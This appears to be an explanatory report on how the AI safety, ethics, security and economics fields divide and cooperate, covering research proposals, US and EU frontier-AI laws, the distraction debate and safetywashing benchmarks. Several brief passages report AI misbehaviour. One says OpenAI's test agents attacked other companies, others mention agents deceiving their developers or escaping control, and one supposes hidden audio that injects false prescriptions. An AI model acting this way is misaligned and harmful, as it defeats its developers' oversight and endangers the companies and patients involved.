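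The researchers favour critical bridging, but they accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and may sometimes be better than a compromise that weakens regulation. They also warn that coexistence makes it easy to borrow another field's concerns without changing anything, which critics call co-optation. The four modes are a way of thinking about the divide, and nobody has counted how common each one is or tested whether bridging leads to better research.

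Bridging the fields could mean connecting people, reconciling their moral and political views, or working on common problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh focus on common problems and expect this to bring people together later. The co-authorship study gives some reason to doubt that, since the fields already share many problems and their members still mostly work apart. Someone probably has to make joint work easier or more rewarding, and the proposals differ on who should do it.

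### Who would do the joint work?

Some proposals mainly require researchers to change how they work. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as a test of whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups equally. The test would also have to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would pass both parts. Roytburg and Miller also want researchers in the two fields to exchange methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside models could improve audits for bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting the public could help in choosing which values an oversight system should enforce.

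Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose workshops where the two sides argue directly, joint attempts to make systems misbehave, and a classification of disagreements that would show when political negotiation has to replace research. They also ask whether current bias and a future loss of control could be points on one scale, as people gradually lose power over decisions that affect them. They link this idea to Kasirzadeh's work on how AI's harms accumulate over time. For example, AI-generated rumours might weaken a country's trust in official warnings while its power company dismisses the engineers who could run the grid by hand. A cyberattack that would once have caused a week of disruption could then cause a disaster.

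This account gives safety researchers a reason to study present harms, and ethics researchers a reason to think about catastrophe. It also requires the most agreement of any basis for cooperation, because researchers would have to agree on a theory as well as a task. Many present harms will never contribute to a catastrophe, and ethics researchers may resent having to claim that a harm might do so before anyone takes it seriously.

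Conference organizers could change what gets published. Roytburg and Miller want joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, events for doctoral students, and reviewers from both fields. The reviewers would probably make the most difference, since authors could satisfy a co-authorship rule by adding a colleague's name. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was recently founded as a professional body for both fields. The association published Roytburg and Miller's study in its conference proceedings in July 2026. They praise the association but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

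The Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, gave more of the work to people who build software. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists more than 45 participants, including the safety researcher David Krueger, staff of Google DeepMind and Meta, and Deborah Raji, who studies AI products that don't work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sets out their five-part research agenda: involving affected communities in safety work, improving filters for harmful content, building open safety tools, managing the risks of agents, and finding harms that current definitions of safety leave out.

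Much of this is practical. Existing filters for child sexual abuse material, for example, typically compare files with the digital fingerprints of known images, so they miss new images made by AI. Mozilla and Columbia have since launched ROOST, which develops free safety tools, making theirs one of the few proposals to have produced a working project. But the participants deferred research on attacks by highly skilled adversaries and on AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and the financial system. Several worked for companies that release open models, which may have influenced the meeting's conclusion that openness can improve safety.

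In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas gave policy researchers the main role and looked for policies that people could support for different reasons. They suggested four areas: rules about publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protecting public debate, and limiting technologies that secretly shape people's behaviour. Three of these overlap with the hazards that recur across the fields, a better match than in most of the other proposals. They also suggested joint research on what changes companies' behaviour, such as whether publicly naming a biased product gets its maker to fix it.

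Stix and Maas use historical examples to argue for a united front. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on specific goals and kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. By contrast, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have reduced their political influence. These examples are suggestive, but both countries had their own reasons to sign the treaty. Stix and Maas also warn that a quick agreement might end a debate that would have produced a better policy.

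Funders need to know which research to pay for first, but lists such as the Singapore Consensus don't rank their topics. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether spending $10 million on it over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers then ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores. Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, followed by testing whether models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

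The exact order means little, because people rated only the areas they knew. Only three people scored the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third with a total of 19.83. The broader pattern is more reliable. Tests and monitoring scored well, while several kinds of security engineering, such as controlling who can access a model, scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve.

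This ranking could help safety and security researchers plan joint work. It can't show what ethics researchers would fund, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded governance and research on how technology and society affect each other. Some respondents did warn that monitoring AI agents overlaps with surveillance and should stay outside direct government control, a concern many ethics researchers share.

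Economists have no distinct role in any of these proposals. This is a serious omission, because many of the disputes are about who pays for safety and who benefits from automation.

### A joint audit of hospital transcription software

Some hospitals use AI to turn recorded consultations into medical notes. François and colleagues cite research in which such software added racial comments, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. All four fields could contribute to an audit of one of these products.

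Suppose the researchers collect 2,000 recordings with patients' consent, including 400 of patients with a strong accent or a speech impairment. They play the recordings to the software with and without the background noise of a busy ward, and count errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

| Conditions | Errors for the 1,600 other patients | Errors for the 400 patients | Errors overall |
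|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 1% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Busy ward | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |

A safety researcher working alone might report only that noise raises the error rate from 1.6% to 3.6%. An ethics researcher who tested the software in a quiet room would find a gap of three percentage points between the groups. They would have to test noise and patient group together to find that, on a busy ward, the software gets one in ten notes seriously wrong for some patients.

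The security researcher would check whether someone could play a hidden message that makes the software record a false prescription. She might then add a filter that sends suspicious recordings to a human typist. If the filter rejects 1% of the larger group's recordings and 12% of the smaller group's, it sends 64 to the typist, 48 of them from the smaller group's 400 patients. Those patients are safer from attack but wait longer for their notes. The economist would work out what the typist costs and how much time the software saves. If it saves a doctor four minutes of writing but needs three minutes of checking, the gain is one minute per patient.

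Each researcher would have to give something up. The safety researcher would spend months on a single product when he would rather learn about AI in general, and he couldn't summarize the result in one score. The security researcher would delay publishing her attack until the supplier had fixed the weakness. The economist couldn't present the average saving as the main result if a minority of patients bore most of the cost.

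The ethics researcher might have to give up the most. She may think the hospital shouldn't record patients at all, yet she would be helping to improve the software and agreeing on an acceptable error rate. In return, the others could accept withdrawing the software as a possible outcome and let patients help decide which errors count as serious. She might also want separate results for five kinds of accent or impairment. With 80 patients in each group and an error rate of 4%, she would expect only about three errors per group, which is too few for a useful comparison. The team would have to collect more recordings or compare fewer groups.

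The researchers would also need to agree in advance on how to respond to a bad result. Otherwise the safety researcher could respond to the 10% error rate by asking for more training data, and the ethics researcher by asking for a ban. They might decide that a ward must stop using the software if it makes serious errors for more than 3% of any group, whatever the average. The hospital would have to accept this rule before the audit began, because none of the researchers has the authority to switch the software off.

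## Which rules and institutions have drawn support from several fields?

People who disagree about which AI risk is worst have often supported the same rules for AI companies. Independent audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements have the widest support. Liability and outright bans also have supporters in every field, but they tend to want different versions.

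Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed closely related laws on frontier AI. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They mainly address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a loss of control. Discrimination by a hiring tool would not meet this definition even if it affected a million women, so the laws address the concerns of safety and security researchers more than those of ethics researchers or economists.

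### Independent audits

An auditor reads a developer's records, questions its staff and reports whether the developer did what it was supposed to do. SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require an annual audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

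The audit checks whether a developer complied with the law, which doesn't prove that its models are safe. If a company promised to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, an auditor could confirm that it ran the tests even if they were too easy to reveal much. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Springfield Business Journal that the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the risks and judge when a model is ready for release.

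Many safety researchers want the same. Ethics researchers would rather have auditors compare error rates between groups of people and publish the full results. Security researchers want to know how well a developer protects its model from theft, but an auditor who takes confidential files home creates a new way to steal them. The law therefore lets developers forbid note-taking and require auditors to work on site. An economist would look at the auditor's incentives, since an audit firm that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

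Support for audits is thus an incompletely theorized agreement, since the fields agree that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own work but disagree about what to judge. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, has said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure.

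SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. But the Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had made concessions, delaying the start from 2027 to 2028, clarifying what an audit should include and specifying that private citizens could not sue under the law.

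### Incident reporting

Incident reporting means telling the government when something goes wrong, so that officials can respond and other developers can avoid the same mistake. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Several fields support incident reporting because none of them can study failures that companies keep secret. Economists would add that companies report too few failures voluntarily, since the company that reports suffers the bad publicity while its rivals get much of the benefit.

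They agree less about what counts as an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked companies including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under the Illinois definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

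Ethics researchers want reports to cover smaller and more common harms, and want the people harmed to be able to file them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from one of SB 315's sponsors, would let the public report chatbot incidents. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what ethics researchers want, because its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

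### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does, but they can lose their jobs for revealing it. A well-known case among ethics researchers is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. A well-known case among safety researchers came in 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

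The four fields' reasons for supporting whistleblower protection are probably more alike than their reasons for supporting any other instrument, since all four depend on people inside companies for information. Security researchers' one reservation is that a leak can also reveal how to attack a system. The Illinois law partly deals with this by protecting disclosures to the authorities. Large developers must also let staff report problems anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation.

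However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it would not help the data workers who label violent material for an outside contractor. An engineer who discovered that a model discriminated against disabled applicants would usually have to rely on other laws.

### Transparency duties

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish information about new models. Large developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks and must summarize the results.

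The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more subjects, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and finished it in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but the AI Act binds them either way, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers must assess four risks in particular: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

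OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Because the code is divided into chapters, each field can find one it likes without agreeing with the other fields about what matters most.

"Transparency" is also the kind of abstraction that Sunstein thought leaves the hard decisions to somebody else. Ethics researchers want to know whose data a company used and who is subject to the system's decisions. Safety researchers want test results, including those for models that a company uses only internally. Security researchers would withhold anything that helps an attacker. Economists want figures that customers can compare, because a company gains little from being safer if nobody can tell.

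### Liability

Liability makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it, and economists value it mainly as an incentive. For example, if an accident would do $1 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of happening, a $2 million precaution that halves the chance prevents $5 million in expected damage. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would have reason to buy the precaution. But a developer with only $300 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by just $1.5 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

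Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Safety researchers who support it often also want compulsory insurance, or rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Ethics researchers care more about compensation and the chance to make a company answer in court. Security researchers face the question of who should pay when a criminal misuses a model, since the criminal may have no money and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution.

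The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People injured by a defective AI product will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a rejected job applicant could not use it. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability. Companies resist liability more than most other duties, which may be why so few AI liability rules have become law.

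### Binding prohibitions

A ban removes the need to measure and price a harm in each case. Besides the manipulation described above, the AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Ethics researchers and civil rights groups had asked for many of these bans. Safety researchers would add limits on what the models themselves may do, such as copying themselves without permission. Security researchers ask whether an inspector could detect a violation, and economists usually want a ban only if the harm clearly outweighs the benefits legitimate users would lose. The fields can support the same ban for these different reasons, but they would draw up different lists of bans.

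### The campaign against a moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the clause was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers supported it. Supporters said that companies couldn't build products for 50 different sets of rules.

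The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. They had very different reasons:

- Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to preserve state laws on children's online safety and privacy.
- Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, objected to "a pause for 10 years in federalism", as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reported.
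- Some other Republicans feared for jobs or worried about deepfakes, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).
- Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, defended what states had already done to protect people from AI's harms.
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought ten years far too long for a technology that was changing so quickly.

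Blackburn and Ted Cruz, a Republican who supported the moratorium, negotiated a compromise. According to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, it was a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's safety and people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the clause, which the Senate did on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to one.

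The vote exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed. The coalition also had an easy task, since its members only had to agree on who would decide on AI laws. A conservative who wanted his state to pass none could vote with a safety researcher's allies who wanted strict ones.

The dispute returned in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that combined audits of leading developers with a three-year block on some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three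 Years* (2026) reported a revolt against the block.

After the two introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act, Trahan proposed changing it to override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". This change would suit many members of the 2025 coalition but give companies much less of the uniformity they want. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

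### How SB 1047 split the coalition

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required more than the later state laws, and it divided people who might have supported a narrower bill. It covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and so caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

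Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, fearing that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for how other people used them. Mozilla had similar concerns, although it has worked with safety researchers on other projects.

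The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Many ethics researchers also think rules should depend more on how a system is used than on its size. Newsom was also protecting an important local industry, which may have influenced his choice of argument.

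The coalition split over the bill because the fields disagree about whether the danger comes from the model or from what somebody does with it, and a developer's liability for a disaster depends on which is true. Newsom then appointed a group of experts that included Li, and their report helped shape SB 53, which he signed in 2025. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's safety plans and whistleblower protection, but not its audits, shutdown requirement or liability for disasters. Illinois passed an audit requirement a year later.

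### Calls for limits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has signatories from all four fields. It appeared in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly and asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Oliver Hart, the safety researchers Bengio and Russell, the computer security researcher Dawn Song, and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs.

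The text lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment and human rights violations as risks. The campaign offers examples of red lines, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that pretend to be human, but it doesn't endorse any particular one and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. The organizers left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most heads of state. In early December there was no sign that governments would meet the deadline.

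The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is more specific. It calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as varied as Hinton, Acemoglu, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Russell mentioned human extinction, the evangelical leader Walter Kim wanted moral limits, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and sell advertisements.

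Here people clearly back one measure for different reasons, although they would still have to decide what counts as consensus or buy-in. In a poll the institute published, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% don't want a race to build it, apparently because only 5% supported unregulated development. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for waiting, since someone can want regulation and still want superintelligence soon.

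"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came from a single industry. All 1,134 of its initial signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Amodei was among them. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if this ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This is a more modest request than the immediate slowdown suggested by CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

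Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival has also slowed down, which would ease the competitive pressure that discourages longer safety tests. The signatories have experienced this pressure themselves, but they also work for the companies that a slowdown would restrict.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not discrimination or jobs.

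Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies plan to set standards together, which could spread good practice but also lets them choose tests they expect to pass.

| Scheme | Outside check | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
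|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not required | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
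| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator, with no common standard | None | None |

The Illinois law is enforceable, but its top fine is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a smaller share for the biggest companies. Still, the attorney general can take a developer to court, whereas a company that ignores the accord mainly risks embarrassment. The accord applies across the country, and it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did so, the companies would find it hard to argue that the steps were impractical.

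### Has any of this reduced harm?

There is no good evidence yet that any of the frontier rules has reduced harm. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

Waiting may not settle the question either. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a law cuts it to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe rises from about 82% to 90%, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers will have to look at things that happen more often, such as how quickly companies fix the faults that auditors find.

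Older audits of ordinary AI products are somewhat encouraging. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Public criticism probably caused the improvement, although more accurate software is not necessarily less harmful if police use it for surveillance.

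A legal duty to commission audits has had less visible results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

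## Is the agreement superficial or strategic?

Some critics call the agreement between fields superficial, because researchers use the same words for different things. Others call it strategic, because one group supports another's cause to gain votes, money or a better reputation. Suppose a safety group and a civil rights group both endorse a bill on AI audits. Their agreement is superficial if the safety group thinks an audit tests whether a system could help someone make biological weapons, while the civil rights group thinks it compares the system's error rates across races. It is strategic if both know the bill is about error rates and the safety group backs it only to get help with a later bill.

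A superficial agreement usually ends when somebody writes down the details. A strategic one can survive that but may end once one partner has what it wanted. Critics have made five main arguments, some of which apply to only one of these two kinds of agreement.

### Do the fields share hazards or only words?

Several fields can put the same phrase on their lists of risks without agreeing about any hazard, because "safety", "governance" and "concentration of power" are broad enough for each field to have a different harm in mind.

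There is good evidence that people use words like "safety" for different aims. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety meant preventing unintended harm in general, including discrimination. People also called California's SB 1047 a safety bill, although it mainly concerned mass casualties and very costly damage. Shared wording can hide different aims in research papers too. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want to explain a model's decisions so that someone can answer for a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure altogether. They concede that their method, which relied on titles and abstracts, can't fully capture researchers' aims.

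Sometimes the fields mean the same harm but disagree about its cause, which is a less serious problem than using the same word for different harms. *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) compares two ways of describing the harm that humanlike chatbots do to people who form relationships with them. People who describe it as a safety problem tend to attribute it to a malfunction or a user's mistake, and they look for a technical fix or a disclosure. People who describe it as an accountability problem blame the way the industry works and want outside regulators to step in.

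The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, and that separating bias, misinformation and privacy from "real" safety is arbitrary. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms may make other threats to humanity worse. These are good reasons for the fields to cooperate, but they don't show that the fields already agree.

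The argument that the fields agree only on wording is strong for concentration of power, a term that covers at least four different problems. It is weak for autonomous weapons, because campaigners from several fields have opposed the same kind of machine since 2015, and 128 governments have now agreed on a text defining it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The best-known exchange about distraction began in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the main demand, that laboratories pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The research they cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language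 models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others.

Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors rejected the letter on 31 March in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter addressed none of the harms companies were already causing, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people didn't have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

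In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* then told people to stop talking about doomsday while AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disagreed that the subject should be set aside.

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
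2. Warnings of catastrophe take up some of them.
3. Without the warnings, these resources would have gone to present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people less worried about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

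Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

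| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
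| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven changes points towards distraction. Its p-value was just above 0.05, and the change did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

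But the experiments left out the scarcity on which the argument depends, because participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a committee with time for ten hearings has to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

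Even records of hearings could be hard to interpret. Suppose a legislature held five hearings on AI in 2022, four of them about discrimination, and 20 in 2023, six of them about discrimination. Critics of the talk about extinction could say that the share of hearings about discrimination fell from 80% to 30%, and defenders could say that the number rose by half. Neither figure shows how many there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms such as discrimination, but there is little good evidence either way about institutions.

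### Borrowed words and flattering tests

Companies and safety groups need the public to trust them, and ethics researchers have earned some trust by documenting harm. A company can adopt these researchers' vocabulary at almost no cost, without changing its budget or cancelling a product, so its use of ethical language is poor evidence that its priorities have changed.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out this gap between words and spending, writing that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought technical research alone could not deal with the dangers, and also wanted research on the institutions and people around AI. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including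 threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres made the harsher charge that the movement to build artificial general intelligence has intellectual roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its members use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which are easier to make safe. The history they trace may help explain some people's goals, but it doesn't show whether a particular researcher is sincere. Many people who now test models for dangerous abilities may never have shared those goals.

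*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives a less accusatory account of how a fairly small AI safety community became influential, one that doesn't assume anyone lied. In this account, the community recruits people through online forums and career advice, and develops its ideas through forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they continue to shape the debate.

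Studies of companies' documents support part of the argument. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 documents from three leading AI companies and concluded that the way companies write about safety strengthens their authority. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Green, Macaskill and Steffeney) raises a similar concern about OpenAI's 2026 proposal to help displaced workers move into care work. These studies show how companies present themselves, but testing whether companies act on what they write would require comparing the documents with budgets and decisions.

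Critics often call this practice "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their environmental record. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to the Bletchley Park meeting. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave it the narrower, measurable meaning of presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 tests of general ability. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates more strongly than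 that with the capability score is hard to distinguish from a test of ability.

| Test | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
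| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

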